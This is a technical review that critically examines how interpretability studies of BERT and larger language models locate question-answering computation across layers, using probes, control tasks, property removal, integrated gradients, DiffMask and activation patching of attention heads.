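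The plots can also mislead in other ways. Van Aken and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the vectors to two dimensions and presented PCA because its clusters were the most distinct. They checked the clusters with k-means in the full space, but chose the number of clusters from the plots. PCA keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, which needn't be the directions that later layers use. Two tokens can coincide in a plot and still have very different start logits if they differ in the other 766 dimensions.

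GPT-2, which the researchers also examined, shows how something irrelevant to the question can dominate a plot. In most layers, the first token was so far from the others that it formed one cluster and everything else formed a second, so the researchers left it out. This is probably the token that later research identified as an attention sink.

GPT-2's results also raise doubts about whether the fourth phase is necessary. In a bAbI example, the question is "What is Emily afraid of?", and the passage says that Emily is a wolf and that wolves are afraid of cats. BERT's last layer separated "cats" from the other words, but GPT-2's kept it grouped with the rest of its sentence. Yet GPT-2 scored 99.9 on bAbI and BERT only 93.4.

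The order of the phases is also uncertain. In *Towards Interpreting BERT for Reading Comprehension Based QA*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2020) used integrated gradients to define what layers do and found that the early layers focus on interaction between question and passage.

### Wrong answers and a probe that guessed

Van Aken and colleagues claim that the hidden states can reveal errors even in early layers. In one SQuAD example, the model wrongly answered "lectures". In the plot, the question's words lie close to the sentence containing "lectures", while the sentence with the right answer doesn't stand out. In other errors, typically those made with little confidence, most tokens stayed in a single cluster and the four phases never appeared.

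The "lectures" plot plausibly explains the error, but it doesn't show how often errors look like this. A plot of a correct answer might also show the question near an irrelevant sentence in some layer. One could easily check this on the whole development set by finding the sentence closest to the question in each layer and counting how often it's the wrong one, for correct and incorrect answers separately.

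The probe for HotpotQA's supporting facts failed in the first five layers, where it predicted the more common label for every sentence, as van Aken and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. If 80% of sentences were irrelevant, a probe that always predicted "irrelevant" would be right 80% of the time without learning anything from the hidden states. In later layers, the fine-tuned model still did little better than BERT without fine-tuning, and they take this as the reason for its weak performance on HotpotQA. That may be right, but the probe could also have missed information that the model had.

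### Control tasks

A high score is ambiguous as well, because the probe is a trained model and may have learned the task with little help from BERT. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, paired part-of-speech labelling with a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag, so that "cloud" might always be tagged as a verb and "within" as a number. Because the tags are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

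They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model that preceded BERT.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe learned random tags almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Van Aken and colleagues also used a nonlinear probe and reported no control tasks.

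Memorisation can distort comparisons between layers too. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that relies on memorised words. The early peak for named entities in BERT could have a similar cause, since a probe that can identify the token "Ireland" needs little context to label it as a place.

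*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for being unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but its random tag never changes, so the ideal solution is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe whose accuracy on random tags was 74.48%, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another experiment in the same paper had suggested the opposite. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline, and *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) compares its probes with both randomised labels and random directions.

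The supporting-facts task needs a different control, however, because random tags work only if a probe can reuse the tags it memorised in training. Words seen in training usually occur again in the test set, but sentences rarely do.

### Information the model doesn't need

Even a perfectly selective probe can only show that the hidden states contain some information. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* that models can retain information that is useless for their task. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs where both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. Yet a probe could read the tense of new sentences from one of these encoders with 82.8% accuracy, where chance was 50%. When the same encoder had trained on an equal number of ordinary pairs, the probe's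 accuracy was 82.9%.

Much of this information came from the encoders' initial, pre-trained word vectors. When the vectors were random instead, the two accuracies fell to about 63% and 64%. But pre-training wasn't the only source. In an artificial task, a network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and half the strings also contained a "c" at a random position. The "c" was noise, but a probe detected it far more often than chance.

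None of these models was a Transformer. The worry is probably greater for BERT, which carries over much more than word vectors from pre-training. If the SQuAD model's hidden states contain roughly as much information about named entities as those of BERT before fine-tuning, that information may be left over from pre-training.

### Removing a property

To find out whether a model uses a property, one can remove that property from its hidden states and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT-base in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe to predict the property, deleted the directions it used from every hidden state, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until no linear probe could do noticeably better than guessing the most common label. Deleting the direction (1, 0), for example, turns the vector (3, 4) into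 (0, 4). As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

The experiments measured how removing a property affected BERT's accuracy on its original task of predicting words. In the main experiment, BERT could see the words it had to predict, and its accuracy was about 94% before any removal. The table shows four of the six properties tested.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal |
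|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity category | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

A probe found the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for always guessing the more common label, but removing this information from the last layer did no harm. Part of speech matters most clearly, because removing it did far more damage than removing random directions.

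Elazar and colleagues count grammatical role as important too, but most of that collapse can be explained by the number of directions deleted, since removing any 738 of 768 leaves very little of a hidden state. They also report that probe accuracy was unrelated to importance across the six properties, although six cases are too few to rule out a fairly strong relationship.

Their results by layer bear on the four phases. A probe could predict part of speech from every layer with over 80% accuracy, yet removing it lowered performance most in layer 11, by 41 points. A curve of probe scores therefore doesn't show where a model uses a property. When they removed part of speech from one of the first seven layers, later layers recovered most of it, probably because the method deletes only what a linear probe can find. So, as with removing heads, a small effect from removing a property doesn't prove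 that the model didn't use it.

### Changing the grammar behind an answer

Elazar and colleagues tested word prediction, not question answering. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) ran a causal test on BERT fine-tuned on SQuAD, changing a property instead of removing it. They paired the passage "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" with the question "Who was desperate?" The answer is both groups or only the rich men, depending on how one parses the sentence.

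They trained probes to read aspects of the sentence's parse tree from the hidden states. For an alternative tree $s'$, they then adjusted the hidden states $z'$ in small steps,

$$z' \leftarrow z' - \eta\,\nabla_{z'} L\big(p(z'),\, s'\big)$$

until the output of the probe $p$ fitted that tree. $L$ measures the mismatch and $\eta$ sets the step size. They passed the edited hidden states through the remaining layers and checked whether the answer was now more or less likely to start in "The smart women". The probes read the grammar well, but the answers didn't change consistently with the tree. The same procedure did work on a BERT model that predicted masked words, so they suspected that the SQuAD model made no use of this grammatical information.

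A year later, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that BERT stores grammatical information more than once. If the probe reads one copy and the model uses another, editing the first leaves the answer unchanged. In a BERT-base model fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0, they estimated that the two halves of each hidden state contained 2.7 and 2.8 nats (a unit of information) about a word's depth in the parse tree, while the whole state contained only 2.8, so the halves held largely the same information.

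To fix this, they hid a random part of the hidden state from the probe at each training step, so that it had to learn to use every copy. These probes were worse at reading grammar than ordinary probes, but edits based on them moved the answers in the expected direction much more clearly. They also wrote the correct parse into layer 4 for questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green. What was green?", which improved the model's F1. They used a different fine-tuned model, so the earlier negative result may still be right for the earlier model. But they compared both kinds of probe on the same model, and the difference shows how easily a causal test can miss an effect.

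An edit may also change more than the experimenter intended. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, tested this in BERT on sentences like "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", where the form of the missing verb depends on "boy". They edited the hidden state to change the subject's grammatical number. They then used a second set of probes to measure whether the edit had fully changed that number (completeness) and whether it had left the grammatical number of "keys" alone (selectivity, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's). Methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, and none was reliable in every layer.

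Canby and colleagues found that methods that remove a property, including the one Elazar and colleagues used, were far less reliable than methods that switch it to another value. This is a reason to trust the experiments with alternative parse trees more than the removal results. But Canby and colleagues tested only two simple properties, and their check also relies on probes.

### Shared words and supporting facts

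The third phase matters most for explaining an answer, because it is supposed to show which sentence the model considered relevant. But a supporting fact often repeats words from the question. In the "detention" example, the question's four content words are "common", "punishment", "UK" and "Ireland". The first sentence of the passage contains all four, counting "punishments", while the second contains none and the third contains one. Van Aken and colleagues say that matching words and linking entities are enough to solve this example. A probe could score well on such passages even if the hidden states only recorded which tokens also occur in the question.

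Shared words can't fully explain why the supporting-fact score rose through the layers of the bAbI model. "Wolves are afraid of cats" shares "afraid of" with the question about Emily, but so do "Sheep are afraid of wolves" and "Mice are afraid of sheep". A second problem with the SQuAD scores is that van Aken and colleagues labelled the sentence containing the answer as the supporting fact, so in late layers the probe may just detect the answer that the model has already picked.

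A balanced set of passages would settle the question about shared words. In half of the passages, the supporting sentence should have more words in common with the question than another sentence has, and in the other half fewer. For the "detention" question, one could replace the supporting sentence with "British and Irish schools often put pupils in detention", which repeats none of the four content words, and add "A common complaint in the UK and Ireland is that punishment is too mild", which repeats all four but doesn't answer the question. A classifier given only the number of shared words should then do no better than chance. It's important to train the probe on the balanced set as well as test it there, since a probe trained on ordinary passages might learn to rely on shared words even if the hidden states contained more useful information.

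If the probe also fell to chance, shared words would be enough to explain its original score. If it stayed well above chance, and above the same probe on BERT before fine-tuning, the SQuAD model's hidden states would contain something more about relevance. The comparison with untuned BERT is necessary because different words, such as "Irish" and "Ireland", can have similar vectors. To rule out the second problem, one could train another probe to find the answer and check whether the supporting fact becomes detectable in an earlier layer than the answer.

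This would still not show whether the model uses the match between question and sentence. The "lectures" error could be used to test this. If the model gave that answer because it matched the question with the wrong sentence, editing the hidden states in a middle layer until the probe picks out the right sentence should raise the start logit of the right answer above that of "lectures", while a random edit of the same size should not.

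## Measuring which words matter at each layer

A probe can find information that the model never uses. Attribution avoids this problem by measuring how much the answer depends on each hidden state. In 2020, Ramnath and colleagues applied it layer by layer to BERT-base and concluded that the early layers relate the question to the passage, whereas van Aken and colleagues, using probes, had placed that step in the later layers.

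### Integrated gradients from inside the network

Ramnath and colleagues computed integrated gradients from the hidden states that enter a layer, instead of from the input words. For layer $l$, they treated the layers below as a black box that produces hidden states $h$, and the remaining layers as a function $F_l$ from those states to the probability of the predicted span. For each passage word $i$,

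$$\mathrm{IG}_i = h_i \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F_l(\alpha h)}{\partial h_i}\,d\alpha, \qquad I_l(i) = \frac{\lVert \mathrm{IG}_i\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert \mathrm{IG}_j\rVert}$$

The baseline is a zero vector, and a 50-step sum approximates the integral. $\mathrm{IG}_i$ is a vector with one attribution for each of the word's 768 numbers. Dividing its Euclidean norm by the sum of the norms for all passage words gives the word's share of importance $I_l(i)$, so the shares add up to 1 in every layer.

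The layers run from 0 to 11, so the scores for layer 0 describe the token vectors before any attention has taken place. (That follows the paper's text. Its pseudocode seems to use the states leaving each layer, so the numbering could be off by one.)

A BERT model fine-tuned on SQuAD 1.1 reached an F1 score of 88.73. Another, fine-tuned on DuoRC, a dataset of questions about film plots with passages of about 500 words, reached 54.80.

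To check which words distinguish the layers, they compared every pair of layers twice, once with only the two highest-scoring words and once with the rest. On SQuAD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence reached 0.72 for the top two words and only 0.26 for the rest. They concluded that a layer's function shows in its top words. But random scores would give a similar result. Two random pairs of words from a long passage rarely overlap, so their divergence is usually at its maximum, while the hundreds of remaining words always overlap a lot.

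### From question words to answer words

They then took the five words with the highest scores in each layer and counted how many were in the answer, how many also occurred in the question, and how many were within five words of the answer. The table shows the percentages for selected layers.

| Layer | SQuAD, question words | SQuAD, answer words | SQuAD, nearby words | DuoRC, question words | DuoRC, answer words | DuoRC, nearby words |
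|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.94 | 26.99 | 9.45 | 17.89 | 35.14 | 27.53 |
| 4 | 18.33 | 30.06 | 11.23 | 20.77 | 33.93 | 26.20 |
| 7 | 12.29 | 32.37 | 12.32 | 10.57 | 41.20 | 31.12 |
| 8 | 18.91 | 30.78 | 12.07 | 8.50 | 40.38 | 22.16 |
| 10 | 10.56 | 34.31 | 13.39 | 5.58 | 43.93 | 15.85 |
| 11 | 12.00 | 34.63 | 13.74 | 6.00 | 44.37 | 33.74 |

On SQuAD, question words become less important from the first layer to the last, while answer words and nearby words become more important. Ramnath and colleagues infer that the model first finds the part of the passage that repeats the question, then concentrates on the answer and its context.

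The trend is real but small. Out of five words, the average number of question words falls from 1.15 to 0.60, and the average number of answer words rises from 1.35 to 1.73. Answer words outnumber question words even in layer 0, so saying that the early layers focus on the question overstates the result. One of the paper's examples has the same pattern. For the question "Why was Polonia relegated from the country's top flight in 2013?", the first three and last three layers all give high scores to words in the answer, "disastrous financial situation". The first three also give high scores to "Polonia", "relegated" and "because".

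The SQuAD results for nearby words are even weaker evidence. Up to ten words are within five words of the answer, so in a 150-word passage about 7% of randomly chosen words would be that close. The observed shares are 9% to 14%.

On DuoRC, the share of nearby words falls from 31.12% in layer 7 to 15.85% in layer 10, then jumps to 33.74% in layer 11. Ramnath and colleagues describe the trends on the two datasets as similar, but the similarity depends on the last layer. Without it, nearby words would become much less important with depth.

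### Four teams and eight appearances

One SQuAD question is "How many appearances have the Broncos made in the super bowl?" According to the passage, the Broncos are one of four teams that have made eight appearances. The passage also contains season records such as 15-1 and 12-4. The model correctly answered "eight", but "four" and "second" also had high importance in its later layers.

In plots of the hidden states, the answer words had moved away from most other words by layer 9, but "four" and "eight" stayed close together in all 12 layers. Ramnath and colleagues could not find the layer where the model distinguishes the two. However, closeness in such a plot does not reliably mean that two words have similar start logits.

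They also examined all 799 SQuAD questions that ask "how many" or "how much". The top five words included 5.6% of the passage's numbers in layer 0, 17.7% in layer 10 and 15.5% in layer 11. On DuoRC, the share rose from 12.9% to 22.6%. They conclude that BERT "distributes its focus over confusing words" in its later layers. Yet it answered 87.35% of these SQuAD questions exactly right, more than the 80.8% that Devlin and colleagues reported for BERT-base on all questions.

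The rise is less puzzling than it seems, partly because the answer to such a question is usually a number. If a passage has six numbers and only the answer is among the top five words, the share is already 16.7%. The rise could therefore come largely from the answer, which becomes more important on all kinds of questions. Ramnath and colleagues don't report the share with the answer excluded.

The other reason is that the attribution explains a probability, and the probability of "eight" also depends on the logits of the other candidate words. Suppose that only three words could start the answer, and that we apply integrated gradients to the final hidden states, where scaling a state scales its logit.

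| Word | Start logit | Start probability | Attribution | Share of importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eight | 4 | 0.867 | 0.82 | 74% |
| four | 2 | 0.117 | −0.29 | 26% |
| teams | 0 | 0.016 | 0 | 0% |

"Four" gets about a quarter of the importance because it lowers the probability of "eight". Taking the length of the attribution removes the minus sign, so a strong competing answer looks like supporting evidence. We would expect a model that has narrowed the candidates down to numbers to give importance to other numbers in a late layer, and this doesn't conflict with high accuracy.

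But this doesn't show how the model chose between "four" and "eight". It might have linked "eight" to the Broncos' appearances, or just picked the number next to "appearances", a word from the question. "Four" could be important in either case. A better test would first change the passage to "one of eight teams that have made four appearances", which should change the answer to "four". It would then try versions where "appearances" is further from the right number.

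A follow-up confirms that an importance ranking reveals little about how a model reaches its answer. In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) used integrated gradients to rank the input words by importance, then removed the most important ones until the model's answer became wrong. For BERT, this took 7.2% of the passage on average, the lowest share among four models. They then compared the removed words with those people had marked as important for 500 questions.

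| Words compared | Share of BERT's words that people also marked | Share of people's words that BERT's list included |
|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 94.9% | 17.45% |
| Without the answer | 22.8% | 5.1% |

Most of the agreement was on the answer itself. For "What was Maria Curie the first female recipient of?", BERT's list contained only "Nobel Prize". The model can't return an answer that has been deleted, so the short lists don't indicate a good explanation, as the paper partly acknowledges. Agreement with people also measures how plausible an explanation seems to them, so the 5.1% doesn't prove that BERT ignored the words people marked.

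### What a layer's score measures

The biggest problem with using these scores to assign functions to layers is that $F_l$ contains layer $l$ and every layer above it. A high score for "relegated" in layer 2 means that the prediction depends on the hidden state at that position, but any layer from 2 to 11 could be using it. If layer 2 passed on its input unchanged, its scores would be identical to those of layer 3. To learn what a layer contributes, one would have to look at how the scores change across it, and preferably intervene on that layer alone.

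A second problem is that the scores belong to positions, which represent single words less and less in later layers. Brunner and colleagues used gradients of the hidden states with respect to the inputs to estimate how much each input token contributes to the hidden state at its own position in pre-trained BERT-base. The median contribution was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, another token contributed more than the position's own token in 30% of cases.

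The word labels still have some meaning at late layers. A linear map followed by a search for the nearest input vector in the same text identified 93% of the tokens from the last layer. So a late hidden state at "four" can usually be recognised as belonging to "four", even though most of its content comes from other words. Much of that content comes from the closest words, so a high score for a word next to the answer may reflect information about the answer that has spread there.

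Scoring a word by the length of its attribution vector can rank words wrongly, because length ignores whether attributions are positive or negative. Suppose one word has attributions (0.5, −0.5) and another has (0.4, 0.2). The first word's attributions sum to zero, but its vector has length 0.71. The second word's sum to 0.6, but its vector has length 0.45, so it ranks lower. Using lengths also loses the completeness property of integrated gradients, which is that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline.

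The zero baseline is a doubtful choice inside the network. BERT rescales every vector at the end of each layer, so no layer receives hidden states close to zero from the one below. The rescaling within the next layer also undoes much of the shrinking along the path. The output may therefore change quickly near zero and slowly over the rest of the path, where most of the 50 steps are. Summing the attributions before taking their lengths would show whether 50 steps were enough, but Ramnath and colleagues don't report doing this.

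Finally, the distribution covers only the passage, so the question's own tokens get no score. The "question words" in the table are passage words that also occur in the question. The results show that these words matter, but they aren't direct evidence that the model relates the question to the passage. The words could matter because the model matches them to the question or because they provide information about the answer.

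### An attempt to reproduce the results

Another team tried to reproduce the 2020 study for the ML Reproducibility Challenge, using its own code, 1,000 examples from each dataset and 25 steps instead of 50. The challenge rejected the team's report in peer review, so its results are useful only as a rough check. The table compares the percentages in the first and last rows of the two studies.

| Words among the top five | Original study | Reproduction |
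|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, question words | 22.9 to 12.0 | 22.5 to 10.4 |
| SQuAD, answer words | 27.0 to 34.6 | 38.1 to 42.9 |
| SQuAD, nearby words | 9.5 to 13.7 | 33.0 to 34.0 |
| DuoRC, question words | 17.9 to 6.0 | 24.0 to 8.7 |
| DuoRC, answer words | 35.1 to 44.4 | 11.8 to 12.9 |
| DuoRC, nearby words | 27.5 to 33.7 | 9.4 to 11.8 |

The fall in question words is the most robust finding, since it appears on both datasets with similar numbers. In the reproduction, the rise in answer words is smaller, and both the rise in nearby words on SQuAD and the large dip on DuoRC before the last layer almost disappear.

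The original nearby-word percentages for SQuAD are close to the reproduced ones for DuoRC, and vice versa. One study may have swapped the datasets, but this is only a guess. The reproduction team also processed DuoRC differently, which could explain some of the gap between the original and reproduced values.

For questions about quantities on SQuAD, the share of the passage's numbers in the top five rose from 6.6% to 9.9%, less than in the original. In the last layer, only 9.48% of the top five words were numbers, or about 0.47 per question, so importance does not seem to be spread over many confusing numbers. On DuoRC, the top five included about two numbers per question.

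### DeepLIFT scores described as attention

A year before the study by Ramnath and colleagues, Arkhangelskaia and Dutta (2019) described a similar shift towards the answer in *Whatcha lookin' at?*, a university seminar report. They applied DeepLIFT to BERT-base fine-tuned on SQuAD 2.0. DeepLIFT is an attribution method that compares each quantity in the network with its value for a reference input and passes the differences back from the output.

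Their example is "when did beyonce start becoming popular?", which the model answered correctly with "late 1990s". In the early layers, the separators scored highest, followed by punctuation and then words related to the question. "Beyonce" scored high up to layer 4, stopped scoring high from layer 5, and scored high again in the last layers. They suggest that the model returns to the question's keywords to verify the answer.

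Arkhangelskaia and Dutta call these DeepLIFT scores "attention", which is misleading. A DeepLIFT score can be negative, which means that the token counted against the output. They describe such a score as low attention, but a token with a large attention weight can have a negative score. A reader who mistook their heat maps for attention maps would wrongly conclude that attention weights had been tested and validated as explanations.

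The evidence is also thin. The paper claims to have clustered the results to find patterns like those in human reasoning, but it shows no clusters and works through only one question. In the output layer, only "late 1990s" gets a high score, which is inevitable because no other token's final hidden state affects the chosen logits.

### Which words the model can already do without

In *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020), De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues object to methods that search for the smallest set of words that preserves a model's answer. In a SQuAD example, such a search kept only the answer span and discarded even the question. A model given only a possible answer will return it, but that doesn't mean it ignored everything else when it read the full text. They call this mistaken inference hindsight bias.

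Their method, differentiable masking or DiffMask, decides which words to hide using only the hidden states up to a certain layer. At each layer $k$, a small classifier votes to keep token $i$ ($v_i^{(k)} = 1$) or mask it ($v_i^{(k)} = 0$), and one vote to mask is enough:

$$z_i = \prod_{k=0}^{l} v_i^{(k)}, \qquad \hat x_i = z_i x_i + (1 - z_i)\,b$$

The method replaces the masked tokens at the *input* with a learned vector $b$ and runs the whole model again. The classifiers learn to mask as many tokens as possible while keeping the output close to the original. Training them on the whole dataset prevents the hindsight bias that comes from searching for a convenient mask for each example.

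De Cao and colleagues first tested DiffMask on an artificial task where they knew the correct attributions. A small network had to determine whether one digit occurred more often than another in a sequence, so it had to count every occurrence of both. DiffMask's attributions had a divergence of 0.00 from the correct ones, compared with 0.27 for integrated gradients.

They then applied it to a BERT-large model fine-tuned on SQuAD. In one example, the question is where the Broncos practised. According to the passage, they practised at Stanford University and stayed at the Santa Clara Marriott. The classifiers could use the hidden states to identify "Santa Clara Marriott" as safe to hide, but only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers. Across the dataset, the classifiers could hide prepositions almost immediately, but usually kept proper nouns until after layer 14. They also kept the question's tokens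 longer than the passage's, a comparison that Ramnath and colleagues couldn't make.

In the higher layers, DiffMask hid over 95% of the tokens and the model still gave its original answer more than 90% of the time. The hidden states in those layers may already identify the answer, which makes this result less impressive. The classifiers could keep the answer and little else, which would bring back much of the hindsight bias. When the model's answer was wrong, the classifiers still kept the right answer's tokens about 60% of the time, perhaps because it remained a serious candidate.

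A second version of DiffMask, which replaces hidden states instead of input tokens, kept the [SEP] tokens in every layer except the last. This is consistent with the no-op account, since a model can depend on an attention sink that adds almost nothing. De Cao and colleagues also point out that [SEP] marks where the question ends.

DiffMask has some of the weaknesses of a probe. Its trained classifiers may detect from the hidden states that a word is irrelevant before the model has used that information. Also, when De Cao and colleagues trained the vector $b$ for a single example in a sentiment model, it replaced every hidden state without changing the output, presumably because the vector itself contained the answer. In Ye and colleagues' tests on changed passages, DiffMask predicted the model's behaviour less well than integrated gradients, although De Cao and colleagues suspect that the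 zero baseline makes integrated gradients unsuitable for word vectors.

### Whether matching happens early or late

The studies seem to disagree about when BERT relates the question to the passage.

| Study | What it measures at each layer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramnath and colleagues | How much the answer's probability depends on each passage position | Repeated question words matter most in early layers |
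| Arkhangelskaia and Dutta | How much each token contributes to the chosen start and end | One keyword matters up to layer 4 and again at the end |
| De Cao and colleagues | Which input tokens the hidden states so far show to be unnecessary | An irrelevant place is dropped after 13 to 16 of 24 layers |
| van Aken and colleagues | Whether a probe can recognise the supporting fact | Scores rise until the late layers |

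The early result and the late ones are compatible, because attribution detects information that the model has yet to use, while a probe detects information already present in the state it reads. Suppose an attention head in layer 6 moves information from "appearances" to "eight", and this is the only step that matches the passage with the question. In layers 0 to 6, changing the state that enters at "appearances" would change the answer, so that word gets a high attribution. From layer 7 on, its score falls because the information is now at "eight". A probe that reads the state at "eight" can detect the match only after layer 6 has moved the information there. Attribution would therefore point to the early layers and the probe to the late ones, even though the match took place in layer 6.

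The high scores for question words in layer 0 therefore show, if anything, that the matching isn't finished at that point, not that it happens there. On SQuAD, question words still made up 18.91% of the top five in layer 8, which suggests that later layers used them too. This fits the late rise in the probe scores and how long it took before DiffMask could discard the Marriott.

The two results conflict only if we read both as claims about where the computation happens, as the studies' own descriptions suggest. Even then, the conflict may be only partial. Van Aken and colleagues saw question words group with the supporting fact in lower layers for some examples, and they note that BERT can run several phases at once because it processes all tokens in parallel.

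A more direct test would be to block passage tokens from attending to question tokens from layer $k$ upwards and find the lowest $k$ at which the answers hardly change. If that were layer 5, the passage tokens would already contain the necessary information from the question by then, whatever a probe finds in layer 10. The passage tokens should still be able to attend to [SEP], so that inactive heads stay inactive. The experiment would only show when information moves from the question to the passage, since attention between passage tokens could still be used to compare candidate answers in later layers.

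## Attention heads that locate the answer in larger language models

Researchers studying BERT have mostly computed a score from attention and then tested whether it was faithful. In *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025) instead first used interventions to find the attention heads that supply the answer, then looked at where those heads attend.

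Researchers have studied Vicuna-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3, which write an answer token by token instead of marking a span. Such a model can answer without using the passage, from facts stored in its parameters during training.

### Patching one component at a time

Activation patching means copying an internal value from one run of a model into another and measuring how the output changes. Basu and colleagues took 1,000 factual questions, such as where the Space Needle is, and had a larger Llama-3 model write a passage for each. They then replaced the answer in each passage with a similar one, such as "New York" for "Seattle". The models would answer "Seattle" from memory, so an answer of "New York" must come from the passage.

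The procedure for one question has five steps:

1. Run the model on the swapped passage and the question. This is the clean run, and the model answers "New York".
2. Run it on a corrupted input, where the passage says that Big Sur is in California and the question has a different subject. "New York" now gets a low probability.
3. Copy one component's output at the last token from the corrupted run into the clean run. The component can be an attention head, a whole attention layer or a feed-forward layer.
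4. Reset everything that this changed in later layers to its clean value, so that only the component's direct contribution to the output differs.
5. Record the probability $p$ that the model still gives to "New York". The component's score is $1 - p$, averaged over all the questions.

If the copy lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the component scores 0.7 on that question. The component produced the copied value for a readable input, so this value is less likely to disrupt later steps than the zeros used to remove heads from BERT.

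The fourth step stops other heads from compensating, but it also hides any head whose effect passes through later layers. In Llama-3-8B, Basu and colleagues looked one step further back and found components that strongly affect the first group but have no clear use for attribution. They therefore identified the heads that deliver the answer, but not what determines where those heads attend.

They next patched the highest-scoring components together. About ten of each model's 1,024 heads (about 1%) were enough for a score above 0.95, which means the average probability of the passage's answer fell below 0.05.

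For answers from memory, they used the same passages with a dash in place of the answer. More than 30 heads were then necessary for a relatively high score, and the feed-forward layers mattered more. (A component with no effect scores 1 minus the clean probability, not zero. If the models were less sure of answers from memory, a high score would have been easier to reach, so this can't explain why they needed more heads.)

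Basu and colleagues describe the overlap between the two groups as low. Their published lists of heads allow a check:

| Model | Heads for the passage | Heads for memory | Heads on both lists | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 30 | 3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14 | 83 | 6 | 1.1 |
| Phi-3 | 14 | 55 | 4 | 0.8 |

Most of the passage heads are not on the memory list, but the two groups overlap several times as much as they would by chance.

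The passage heads also matter outside the artificial questions. Cutting their direct connections to the output lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 0.84 to 0.12 on NQ-Swap, a dataset of search questions whose passages contain a substituted answer. The selection is also stable, since 200 questions produced the same 14 heads as 1,000, in nearly the same order.

### Attribution from a single head

A few of the passage heads put most of their attention within the passage on the answer. In Vicuna, head 30 of layer 18 did this most clearly. Other heads in the group spread their attention across the answer and other tokens, so a head can help supply the answer even when its attention map is hard to read.

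Basu and colleagues turned this into an attribution method, AttnAttrib, which uses one head. As the model generates each token of its answer, the method finds the sentence of the passage where that head's attention peaks. It then ranks these sentences by attention weight and returns the top few, without an extra run of the model.

They compared it with four alternatives:

- asking the model to name its source along with the answer
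- asking for the source in a second run
- using a separate text encoder to find the sentence most similar to the answer
- using gradients to find the most influential token

AttnAttrib did better than the baselines on NQ-Swap, Natural Questions and the HotpotQA questions that need at most one step. On HotpotQA, its F1 was about 20% higher.

It did less well when the answer required several facts. For Llama-3-8B, F1 fell from 0.59 on one-hop questions to 0.51 on two-hop questions. F1 was only 0.14 on yes/no questions but rose to 0.48 when the model had to include supporting words from the passage. This makes sense for a head that copies answers, because the passage usually doesn't contain a "yes" to copy.

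None of the four alternatives uses attention, so the benchmarks don't establish that the causal test was necessary. Averaging all heads, or choosing one only because its attention is concentrated, might have worked as well. Most of the benchmark labels also record where the answer is, not which sentence the model used. A test on long answers is better evidence of faithfulness. In that test, removing the sentences AttnAttrib picked changed the probability of the response more than removing those picked by the other methods.

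### The head keeps attending when the answer comes from memory

The most important result for interpreting attention came from the passages with a dash. One says that the Vinson Massif, a mountain in Antarctica, is "Located in —". The models answered such questions from memory, yet the attribution head attended strongly to the dash. Someone who saw that sentence highlighted would conclude that the model had found "Antarctica" there. Attention can therefore locate where an answer belongs even when the model didn't get the answer from there.

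This finding has a gap, because a dash isn't a competing answer. To show that attention can locate a candidate that the model then rejects, one would need to take the passages that say "New York" but for which the model answered "Seattle", and check whether the head still attended to "New York".

The dash may also be relevant to the answer, because the hidden state at that position can contain information about the Vinson Massif from earlier words, which the head could pass on to aid recall. Head 24 of layer 17 in Llama-3-8B, one of the two heads shown attending cleanly to the answer, is also on the memory list.

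Basu and colleagues also tried to make the models answer from the passage by multiplying the highest attention score in the passage by 10 before the softmax, in every head of three layers. They report that the models then gave the passage's answer to 92% of the memory questions, although it's unclear what that answer would be if the passage had only a dash. Adding the sentence that AttnAttrib picked to the prompt raised accuracy on the benchmarks by up to 9%. A head can help find the right sentence even when it doesn't explain the model's first answer.

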